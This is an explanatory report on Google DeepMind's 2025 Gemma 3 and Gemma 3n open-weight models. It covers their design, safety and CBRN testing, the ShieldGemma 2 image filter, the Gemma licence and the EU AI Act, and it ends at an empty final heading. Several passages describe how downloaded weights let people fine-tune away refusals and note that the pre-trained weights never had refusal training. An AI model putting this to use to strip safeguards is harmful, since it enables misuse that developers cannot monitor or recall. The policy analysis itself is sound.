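# Gemma 3 and Google DeepMind's 2025 open-weight models: safety testing, licence and the debate over risk

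## The 2025 Gemma models and what releasing weights means

Gemma 3 is a family of small language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released on 12 March 2025. Anyone who accepts Google's licence can download the models, run them on their own hardware and alter them. Gemma 3n, a version for phones and laptops, followed in early summer. The first Gemma models, with two and seven billion parameters, came out in February 2024. Google bases Gemma on the research behind Gemini, a family of larger models that it keeps on its own servers.

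A developer that releases a model's weights has to do most of its safety work beforehand. Google trained Gemma 3 to refuse certain requests and tested it before release. It also offered developers an image filter called ShieldGemma 2 and attached a licence that forbids some uses. How much these measures can achieve depends on what people receive when they download the model.

### Weights, hosted and downloaded

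A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good. The software that runs the function is widely available, so the weights are the valuable part, and anyone who has them has the model. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each.

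People who use Gemini never receive such files. Google runs the model in its own data centres, so every request passes through computers it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can run it offline, combine it with other models, connect it to tools and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge.

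Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, or continue training it on new data. A model's tendency to refuse some requests depends on its weights, so further training can remove it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and even well-meant fine-tuning can lead to harmful behaviour. A separate filter works no better against someone who holds the weights, because that person can leave it switched off.

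In Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) invited developers to try the model in a browser through Google AI Studio or download it from sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Google can cut off a user of AI Studio, but it has no equivalent way to cut off someone running the model on their own laptop.

The developer also cannot take the release back. Hosting sites can delist a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else stored or reposted. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Products built on the old version keep its faults. Google DeepMind's Gemma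 Team wrote in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that "the irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment".

Developers have some partial substitutes for monitoring. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that help to trace altered versions to their source, and checks on the derivatives that people post publicly. A developer can also study abuse of its own hosted models to infer what people may be attempting with the downloadable ones. None of these methods reveals what someone does with a private copy unless the output or the altered model appears in public.

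The benefits come from the same properties. A local copy keeps data private, lets outside researchers audit and repeat experiments on a fixed model, and makes users less dependent on a few companies. It also allows work that the developer might never have done. As examples, Farabet and Warkentin pointed to BgGPT, a Bulgarian-first model that the institute INSAIT made from Gemma, and AI Singapore's SEA-LION v3, which serves the languages of Southeast Asia. Both projects relied on the freedom to retrain, and removing a model's refusals requires the same freedom.

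Google calls Gemma an "open model", though "open-weight" is more exact. Google published the parameters but not the training data, and Gemma 3's licence has restrictions that stop the model from being open source in the usual sense.

### Gemma 3

The family launched in four sizes, named for their approximate parameter counts. All four produce only text, but the three larger models also accept images. A separate network of about 400 million parameters, the vision encoder, condenses each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes along with the words. The context, the amount of material a model can take in at once, is 128K tokens for the three larger models and 32K for the smallest.

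| Model | Training tokens | Image input | Context | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 4-bit weights with cache for 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | No | 32K | 2.0 GB | 0.5 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 4B | 4 trillion | Yes | 128K | 8.0 GB | 2.6 GB | 7.3 GB |
| 12B | 12 trillion | Yes | 128K | 24.0 GB | 6.6 GB | 21.5 GB |
| 27B | 14 trillion | Yes | 128K | 54.0 GB | 14.1 GB | 32.8 GB |

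Google published two sets of weights for each model size. The pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. The instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and to refuse some of them.

The Gemma Team trained every size by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the output of a larger "teacher". In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, perhaps 60% for one and 25% for another, so each example carries more information. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 entries, and using all of them at trillions of positions would take too much computation. For each token, the team therefore sampled 256 entries according to the teacher's probabilities, set all the others to zero, rescaled the sampled ones to add up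 to one, and trained the student to match that distribution. In the team's experiments, a smaller teacher produced better students when training was short, but a larger one did when training was long.

Much of the remaining engineering went into saving memory. As a model like this generates text, each layer keeps a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, and with long documents the cache can take up more memory than the weights. Gemma 3 has five "local" layers, which use only the latest 1,024 tokens, for every "global" layer, which uses the entire context. At 32,768 tokens, the cache should therefore be about a fifth of the size it would be with global layers alone. The team found that changing the ratio of local to global layers barely affected the quality of the model's predictions.

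Compression, or quantisation, further reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The team fine-tuned each model, typically for 5,000 more steps, so that the compressed version would reproduce the original's probabilities. Quantisation shrinks the 27B model from 54.0 to 14.1 gigabytes. A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the compressed model with nearly 10 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for a conversation of moderate length. A full 32K-token cache brings the total to 32.8 gigabytes, which requires a larger card. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes, can hold the uncompressed model and the same cache, which together take up 72.7 gigabytes.

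Farabet and Warkentin presented Gemma 3 as the most capable model that runs on a single processor, alongside a chart showing that some competing models needed an estimated 32 H100s. Needing that much hardware limits who can run a model privately, even when its weights are public, but Gemma 3 27B largely removes that limit.

### What it could do in March 2025

People liked the 27B model's answers nearly as much as those of the best hosted models at the time. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, it had a preliminary score of 1338 on 8 March 2025, tied for ninth place. The leader, a preview of xAI's Grok 3, had 1412. On the site's Elo scale, a 74-point gap means that voters would choose the leader about 60% of the time. Gemma 3 also scored higher than some far larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion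 parameters (1318), and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (1269). Its predecessor of the same size, Gemma 2 27B, scored 1220.

But Gemma 3 27B scored well below Gemini 2.0 Pro on two tests of knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored 42.4%, against 64.7% for Gemini and 34.3% for Gemma 2 27B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 10.0% against Gemini's 44.3%. The two models were close on MATH, a collection of competition problems, where Gemma 3 scored 89.0% and Gemini 91.8%.

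A small model has less room to store facts, which probably explains much of this pattern. The science and fact scores are more useful for assessing dangerous knowledge than the Arena rating, which mostly reflects how much readers like the answers. But these scores are still only a rough guide, because none of the tests measures how much a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and a user can make up for missing facts by giving the model documents to work from.

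### Gemma 3n and other variants

Gemma 3n applied the same idea to less powerful hardware. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) introduced an early version on 20 May 2025 for phones, tablets and laptops that works without an internet connection. Google released the full version on 26 June. The model accepts text, images, audio and video. Google uses the same architecture for Gemini Nano, the model behind AI features in its own apps and on Android devices.

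Gemma 3n comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective". They contain about 5 and 8 billion parameters, but *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that they need only about as much fast memory as ordinary models with 2 and 4 billion. The saving comes from per-layer embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, and Gemma 3n has a separate set for each layer. A device can keep these on its main processor and load only the core weights into the scarcer memory of its graphics or AI chip. E2B can then run in as little as 2 gigabytes of memory, and E4B in 3.

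The larger model also contains the smaller one. Google trained the two together, so developers can download either, or extract a model of intermediate size to suit a particular device. An audio encoder turns every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token, which lets the model transcribe recorded speech or translate it into another language. At launch it handled clips of up to 30 seconds.

Sanseviero and Ballantyne reported in June 2025 that E4B was the first model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to score more than 1300 on Chatbot Arena. That is within 40 points of Gemma 3 27B's score in March. The comparison is rough because Arena scores shift as new models and votes come in, but it suggests how quickly conversational ability was moving from data-centre hardware to phones.

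Google's other Gemma releases of 2025 included ShieldGemma 2, the image filter built on the 4B model; MedGemma, for medical text and images; and a version of Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters.

### How far the models have spread

When Gemma 3 was released, Farabet and Warkentin reported that the earlier Gemma models had over 100 million downloads and that other developers had made more than 60,000 variants. Downloads reached 160 million by late June 2025 and, according to Google's *Gemma 4* launch post, over 400 million by April 2026. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* on 20 August that downloads had passed one billion, with over 100,000 published variants.

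These are Google's own counts, and they cover every generation of Gemma. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* pointed out that Google published no method and no breakdown by model, year or platform, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the billion were copies of Gemma 3. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because one developer's automated system may fetch the same files many times, and a single download can serve thousands of people. The total leaves out Google's own integrations in Android and Chrome. The exact number hardly matters for the question of recall, since even a small fraction of a billion is far more copies than anyone could trace.

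### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind first published the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks from its most capable models, in May 2024. Version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, was in force when Gemma 3 came out. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) defined as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless someone takes measures against it. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the least ability each would require. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for example, a model reaches the level if it can substantially increase the ability of an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties. Other levels concern cyberattacks, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

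Google tests its leading models regularly, with alerts set to go off before a model reaches a critical level. If one goes off, the company can strengthen its security against theft of the weights, add safeguards to the deployed model, or hold back the release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains the concern about theft: "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards." An open release gives everyone that access. Version 2.0 of the framework still allows for an open release at a critical level, because Google may relax the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

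## How Google tested Gemma 3 and built an image safety filter

Google did not need that exception for Gemma 3 because it judged the model's knowledge of weapons to be low. It based this judgement on a short set of tests and assumed that its testing of more capable models covered most of the remaining risks.

### Filtering and fine-tuning

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google filtered the model's training data to remove certain personal information and other sensitive material, and to make unsafe output less likely. Filtering is especially valuable in an open-weight model because users can train the model to stop refusing requests, but they have to find and supply any knowledge it never acquired. Google did not publish how much data it removed or say whether the filter covered technical material relevant to weapons.

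The team tested whether the models reproduce their training data by giving them 50-token passages from it and comparing the next 50 tokens they produced with the original. Gemma 3 copied text at a much lower rate than earlier Gemma and Gemini models, and Google's automatic detector found no personal information in the copied text.

Google then fine-tuned the models to avoid six kinds of content, in line with its policies for Gemini: child sexual abuse and exploitation; personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers; hate speech and harassment; dangerous or malicious content, including promotion of self-harm and instructions for harmful activities; sexually explicit content; and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The team combined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning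 from human feedback. For the second method, people rate answers, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Google filtered the training data for the pre-trained models but did not train them to refuse requests, so someone who wants a Gemma 3 without refusals can start from those models.

### Testing against the content policies

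Google tested how well the instruction-tuned models followed its policies by sending them many machine-written prompts meant to draw out forbidden content. Human raters judged whether each answer broke a policy. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls the violation rate "significantly low overall" but gives no figure or breakdown by policy.

Even a violation rate would be hard to interpret without another model's result on the same prompts. A rate of 2% is impressive if most models fail on those prompts, but poor if almost none do. Google published such comparisons a month later for a hosted model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) shows that, in automated tests, its violation rate was 1.0 percentage point lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on text prompts and 1.5 points higher on image prompts.

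Google described its testing of Gemma 3n in more detail in the *gemma-3n-E4B-it* model card. It reported that several teams tried to provoke harmful answers concerning child safety, content such as harassment and gore, and stereotypes or bias. Staff outside the development team ran separate "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision, and kept the prompts from the developers so that they could not train the model to pass. Google ran the tests without any safety filters, which is the right condition for a model that people will run themselves. It found "minimal policy violations" with text, image and audio prompts, and a significant improvement over earlier Gemma models on severe violations, but again gave no rates. The prompts were mainly in English, although the training data covered more than 140 languages.

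These results are most useful to developers who plan to use the models without modifying them. They provide little information about a copy that someone has fine-tuned to comply with every request. In that case, the information the model can provide matters more than which requests it originally refused.

### The test of dangerous knowledge

Google added a test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge because Gemma 3 had improved in science and mathematics. On HiddenMath, a set of competition-style problems that Google keeps off the web, the 27B model scored 60.3%, up from 14.8% for Gemma 2 27B. The team used internal multiple-choice questions for the biological, radiological and nuclear topics. For chemistry, it used questions about chemical hazards by Macknight, Aung and Gomes, which Google's report cites only as "Personal Communication".

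The team concluded that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas was low. It published no scores, pass mark or number of questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test or see how close the models came to a worrying result. In the launch post, Farabet and Warkentin wrote that the results indicated "a low risk level", which goes further than the team's finding about knowledge.

Google explained its reasoning about such questions in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on a later family of hosted models. The questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A model that scores low, as Google reported Gemma 3 did, is therefore less likely to be dangerous. A high score is less informative, because the model may still be of little practical help.

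It is still weak evidence about what someone could do after supplying the missing facts. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can plan a procedure, notice a mistake or work out why an experiment failed. "Low" is hard to interpret without a score. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that scores 30% knows almost nothing, while one that scores 60% knows a good deal and may still fall short of an expert.

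Google could have added tests used in other evaluations. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier, a hosted model, scored 84% on 1,273 biology questions and 66% on 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. Amazon also used open-ended questions, which required the model to understand how the steps of a procedure depend on each other. Google had also gone beyond multiple choice when testing its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that people assessed the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear domains.

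A much more expensive method is to test what people can do with a model's help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 46 technical experts and 32 operational experts graded attack plans. At least two experts of each kind rated every plan, so the researchers could assess both whether the science was right and whether the plan would work in practice.

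Google also dropped the hacking tests it had run on the previous generation. It had tested Gemma 2 27B on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes that model as much less capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro on them. The Gemma 3 report has no such test, even though the 27B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 20.4% for Gemma 2 to 29.7% for Gemma 3.

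Gemma 3n's model card includes no hacking test or CBRN result. That omission is easier to defend for this model because its E4B version scored 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, which is about what random guessing would score.

### Relying on tests of stronger models

Google justified its short list of tests with the rule of thumb that thorough testing of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones". If the best available model can't give serious help with a weapon, a model that is worse at everything relevant shouldn't be able to either. The team reserved in-depth assessments for models that might pose a heightened risk. It was willing to depart from the rule when a model improved sharply, as it did with the CBRN test.

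The rule requires a stronger model that Google has tested thoroughly, but the Gemma Team did not say which model it meant. Gemini 2.0 Pro would fit, since it beat Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks that the team reported. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a less certain choice. It scored lower than Gemma 3 27B on MATH (86.5% against 89.0%) and HiddenMath (52.0% against 60.3%), but much higher on GPQA Diamond (59.1% against 42.4%), a science benchmark that probably matters more for CBRN knowledge.

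On 12 March 2025, outsiders could check only part of this argument. Google had published results on dangerous capabilities for the first Gemini models, and had compared Gemma 2 with Gemini 1.5 Pro on hacking. The Gemini 2.0 Flash model card of 15 April confirms that Google ran the evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework, but it doesn't include the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March and still had no safety report on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the delay as an apparent breach of Google's public commitments.

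Results that Google published later support its view of Gemma 3. Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, had not reached the Critical Capability Level for CBRN. But the same assessment found that the model had accurate and detailed technical abilities, which could lower some barriers for people with few resources. Gemma 3 was probably well below the critical level, although nobody outside Google could have established this from the tests available when it was released.

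Google later applied the rule more transparently. In December 2025, its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on test results for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which were already public. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* covers CBRN, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, along with an exploratory assessment of misalignment. Google also keeps both models on its own servers.

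The rule is harder to apply when the weaker model is open-weight, because users can change it after the comparison. Someone could train Gemma 3 on specialised material until it outperforms a stronger general model in a narrow field. Google's tests of Gemini would still indicate an upper limit on Gemma 3's abilities, but only if Google tried as hard to bring out Gemini's dangerous abilities as outsiders might with Gemma. The comparison also has to concern ability alone, since a downloaded model lacks the monitoring that protects a hosted one.

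### What the Frontier Safety Framework required

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) plans regular testing for "our most powerful frontier models", which did not include Gemma 3. The framework has no separate procedure for open-weight releases.

Google's protections for a model at a critical level are of little use once the weights are public. An open-weight model's safety against severe misuse therefore depends almost entirely on its lacking the dangerous ability. This is a reason to test it more thoroughly than a hosted model of equal ability, and to leave a wider margin for error.

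The framework also allows weaker security when a model's abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Google reasoned similarly when it predicted that Gemma 3 would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger open models were already available. Version 3.1, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows the company to check whether a model below the frontier has improved enough to need a full assessment, but doesn't require it to.

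Farabet and Warkentin defended "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities", and the Gemma Team wrote about balancing development speed with targeted testing. This is a reasonable way to divide limited time. Dozens of weapons experts would learn little from studying Gemma 3 1B, which scored 19.2% on GPQA Diamond, and would lose months they could use to study a model that might be dangerous. The argument is weaker for the 27B model, and it doesn't explain why Google withheld the scores from tests it had already run. Google could have published them, along with Gemini's scores on the same questions, without revealing the questions.

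### ShieldGemma 2

Google released ShieldGemma 2 on the same day as Gemma 3. It is a version of Gemma 3's 4B model fine-tuned to judge whether an image breaks a written policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends it as a filter for images going into another model, and developers can also use it to screen the output of an image generator. It does not check Gemma 3's answers, which are always text.

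The developer supplies an image and a policy, and the model returns a probability that the image violates the policy. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on the filter, provides three default policies. They prohibit explicit or graphic sexual acts; content that facilitates or encourages dangerous activities, such as making explosives; and shocking or gratuitous violence. The prompt asks whether the image violates the policy and tells the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". The software doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to those two words and combines them:

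probability of violation = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", so when T is 1, e^(LL(Yes)/T) equals that probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 spread over other words. The result is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 when α is 0, and 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, when α is 0.1.

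Raising α moves the result towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. With 0.03 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No", an α of 0.1 reduces the result from 0.75 to 0.54, which makes sense because the model has barely answered the question. Raising T also moves the result towards 0.5, by shrinking the gap between the two words' scores. The developer then chooses a threshold for blocking images, so a children's app might block everything above 0.3, while an art site might block only images above 0.8.

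To train the filter, ShieldGemma 2, the team used Google's Imagen models to generate about 10,000 images for each policy, from prompts that combined a topic, a setting, a region and an artistic style. To add real photographs, it sampled a collection of about 10 billion web images, kept those whose captions a text classifier had rated at least slightly suspicious, and randomly selected 120,000. It also created borderline cases from prompts that an earlier filter, ShieldGemma 1, had misclassified. Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training images using the written policies and a few examples. This avoided extensive human labelling, but ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policies as Gemini did, including any mistakes.

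The team compared the filter with plain Gemma 3 4B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard, an earlier image filter with 7 billion parameters. The table shows F1 scores on the internal test, with all four models using Google's policies. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that break the policy, with recall, the share of violating images that the filter catches.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard |
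|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Dangerous | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Violent | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The extra training improved on plain Gemma 3 by 5 to 10 points. For violence, ShieldGemma 2's precision was 80.3% and its recall 90.4%, so about one in five flagged images was acceptable and about one in ten violent images got through. But the internal test had only about 500 images per policy, and Google had generated them in much the same way as its synthetic training data, which probably made the test easier.

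ShieldGemma 2 did worse on an outside benchmark, UnsafeBench. Its F1 for sexual content was 64.2, still ahead of GPT-4o mini at 57.1 and plain Gemma 3 at 50.4. Google had first relabelled the images to match its own policies, which is a fair way to test whether a filter follows them but makes the results hard to compare with other research. Few dangerous or violent images remained after the relabelling, so the team mainly reported how often each model correctly passed harmless ones. For dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 passed 88.7% of the harmless images, compared with 93.8% for plain Gemma 3, but it caught every dangerous image, while plain Gemma 3 caught 80%.

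Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, measured a higher F1 of 76.7 for ShieldGemma 2 on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench. They work for a company with a competing filter. The score is less favourable than it looks because 683 of the images were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every image would get an F1 of 78.6. Its accuracy would be 64.8%, the same as they measured for ShieldGemma 2.

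Google acknowledged that the filter does not handle harm from text within an image or from conversations that mix text and images. Panchal and colleagues tested it on 44 images whose safety depended mainly on the text in them. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 of the 25 unsafe images but also flagged 14 of the 19 safe ones. Developers can write their own policies, but Google fine-tuned the filter only for sexual, dangerous and violent content.

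A project led by Google DeepMind researchers suggests that the definitions are also too narrow for some users. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked people in Ghana, Nigeria and India to find harmful output from image generators, and collected about 26,000 examples. At a threshold of 0.5, ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the images as safe under all three policies. Many of these showed stereotypes or hate symbols, which the policies don't cover. But it also passed 85% of the images that participants had marked as sexually explicit. Part of this gap probably reflects different standards. Google's policy prohibits only explicit or graphic acts, while participants also objected to some images that were merely intimate, including one of two people sharing an umbrella.

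ShieldGemma 2 protects only products whose developers install it, and they must then run a second model. In the test by Panchal and colleagues, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a high-end gaming graphics card. Checking an image against all three policies takes three requests, although the software can process the image once and reuse the result.

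## The Gemma licence, its critics and the move to Apache 2.0

ShieldGemma 2 is optional, but Google's licence applies to everyone who uses Gemma 3 or Gemma 3n. The licence is a contract, the Gemma Terms of Use, which bans the uses listed in a separate Gemma Prohibited Use Policy. Critics said such restrictions discourage companies from adopting a model, and in April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence instead.

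### What users may and may not do

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025) allow anyone to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, and companies to build commercial products on them without paying Google. Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts commercial use above certain user thresholds, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains, but Gemma's terms have no such limit. Using or sharing a model counts as accepting the terms, wherever the copy came from. Google claims no rights in the models' output. It offers no warranty and, as far as the law allows, accepts no liability for damages.

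Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans four broad kinds of use:

- generating content that violates anyone's rights, such as copyright;
- carrying out or assisting dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, including child sexual abuse, terrorist content, malware, scams, harassment and tracking people without their consent;
- generating and distributing content meant to mislead, including defamation and undisclosed impersonation;
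- generating sexually explicit content, except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes.

Some of the detailed rules go further than these headings suggest. The part on misleading content also bans automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as employment, finance, housing and healthcare. Another rule bans attempts to get around safety filters, with no exception for researchers looking for weaknesses. The policy does not name chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although its bans on facilitating crime and violence would cover most attempts to make them. Google may also update the policy, so a use permitted today could become a breach later.

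### Passing the restrictions on

Anyone who shares Gemma or a modified version must make the use restrictions an enforceable part of their agreement with the recipient. They must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of Google's terms and mark any files they have changed. If they share the actual files, they must include a short text notice that refers to the terms. Each recipient takes on the same duties, so the restrictions should still apply however many times the model is passed on.

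These duties also apply to "Model Derivatives", which include modified copies of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model trained on Gemma's weights, operations or output to perform similarly. A new model that shares no weights with Gemma can therefore be a derivative if it was trained on answers generated by Gemma. The answers themselves are not derivatives, so a shop can publish product descriptions generated by Gemma without passing anything on. The terms do not define "similarly", so it is hard to tell whether they cover a model that took only 1% of its training data from Gemma.

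Under the Gemma licence, Google reserves the right to restrict someone's use of the models "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes they are breaking the terms. It may also terminate the agreement over a breach of any term, and the licence gives no grace period to fix it. The user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives that they possess or control.

### A firm that sells access to a fine-tuned model

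If a firm fine-tunes Gemma 3 12B to help with recruitment and sells online access to it, its model is a Model Derivative. The terms count a hosted service as distribution, even though customers never receive the weights. The firm can set its own price, keep its weights private and add conditions that don't conflict with Google's. It must write the use restrictions into its customer contract, notify customers of them and supply a copy of Google's terms. It doesn't need the text notice, because it isn't sharing files.

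A customer can use the service to draft job advertisements, and Google claims no rights in them. A customer who lets the model automatically reject applicants breaks the policy, and the firm also breaks the terms if it permits this. A customer who trains a smaller model to imitate the service probably creates another Model Derivative and has to pass on the restrictions when sharing it. If Google terminates the firm's agreement, the firm must delete the original model and its own fine-tuned version.

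### How the terms changed

The first version of the terms, from February 2024, also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. In *Gemma*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected that one of the main benefits of running your own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. He then found similar clauses in the Stable Diffusion and BigScience Open RAIL-M model licences.

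The next version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), dated 1 April, dropped the requirement to replace old versions. On 9 April, Warkentin and Fine (2024) announced in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers* that the company had updated its terms to provide more flexibility. Willison's objection was reasonable, but the requirement could have been useful for safety, because Google cannot recall a model and this was the closest thing to a recall in the licence.

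On 24 March 2025, twelve days after Gemma 3's launch, Google revised the Gemma terms, changing only how they identify the models they cover. The April 2024 version referred to Google's Gemma website, while the new one lists the models in an appendix. This made little practical difference to users of Gemma 3, although a fixed list makes it easier to put a later model under another licence.

### The critics and Google's defence

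Much of the criticism concerned business rather than safety. The day after Gemma 3's launch, *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that restrictive licences slow the adoption of open-weight models because they expose companies to legal risk and attach conditions to the models that companies fine-tune. It added that while the commercial value of open models is still uncertain, companies have little reason to overrule lawyers who advise against using them. The same post announced OLMo 2 32B, a competing, fully open-source model that the newsletter's author had helped to build.

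In September 2025, in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Willison described Gemma's licence as "slightly janky". He uses the word for licences that don't match the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. One of the definition's ten points, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans particular uses fails even if most people would agree with the bans. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* criticised custom AI licences that borrow the language of open source but add restrictions that break its principles.

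The European Open Source AI Index's *Gemma* entry also classes the licence and terms as not open by the Initiative's definition. The index credits Google with describing the model's architecture in detail and providing an adequate model card. But it found no training code and no details of the pre-training or instruction-tuning data, gaps that a more permissive licence would not have filled.

Google had defended its approach when it launched the first Gemma models. *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) acknowledges the benefits of letting people use and modify software without restriction, but argues that this freedom can raise risks when malicious actors have it. Google therefore asked users to agree to avoid harmful uses, and called Gemma an "open model" because its terms were not an open-source licence.

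RedMonk's *AI* (2024) commended Google for this choice of words, contrasting it with Meta's description of Llama as open source despite the restrictions in its licence. RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts Google among its customers, also observed that the more accurate label had done Google no harm. The praise is fair, but it does not answer the complaint that the terms create legal risk for companies.

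### The exemption in the EU AI Act

Whether a licence counts as open source also matters under the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. If they are outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

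In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. For Gemma 3 27B, this gives 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10^24, not counting the teacher model. The 12B model comes to about 8.6 × 10^23, and the 4B model is just below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^22. All three are well below 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk and the exemption no longer applies.

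It is unclear whether Gemma's licence meets the Commission's guidelines. They require a licence to allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under the same or comparable conditions. But they accept specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Gemma's licence has none of the restrictions that the Commission gives as examples of disqualifying terms, such as a ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users.

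The bans on malware and terrorist content would probably pass as safety terms, but the bans on spam and nearly all sexually explicit content are harder to justify on safety grounds. The Commission also expects the provider to guarantee that it will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use, whereas Google reserves a right to do so and can change the list of banned uses. Gemma 3 therefore probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

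Losing the exemption would be a small burden for Google. It has until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and it has to prepare similar documents for Gemini anyway. A firm that fine-tunes Gemma 3 12B would be affected even less. It would normally take on a provider's duties only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training computation, equivalent to training this model on about 4 trillion tokens.

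### What the licence can do for safety

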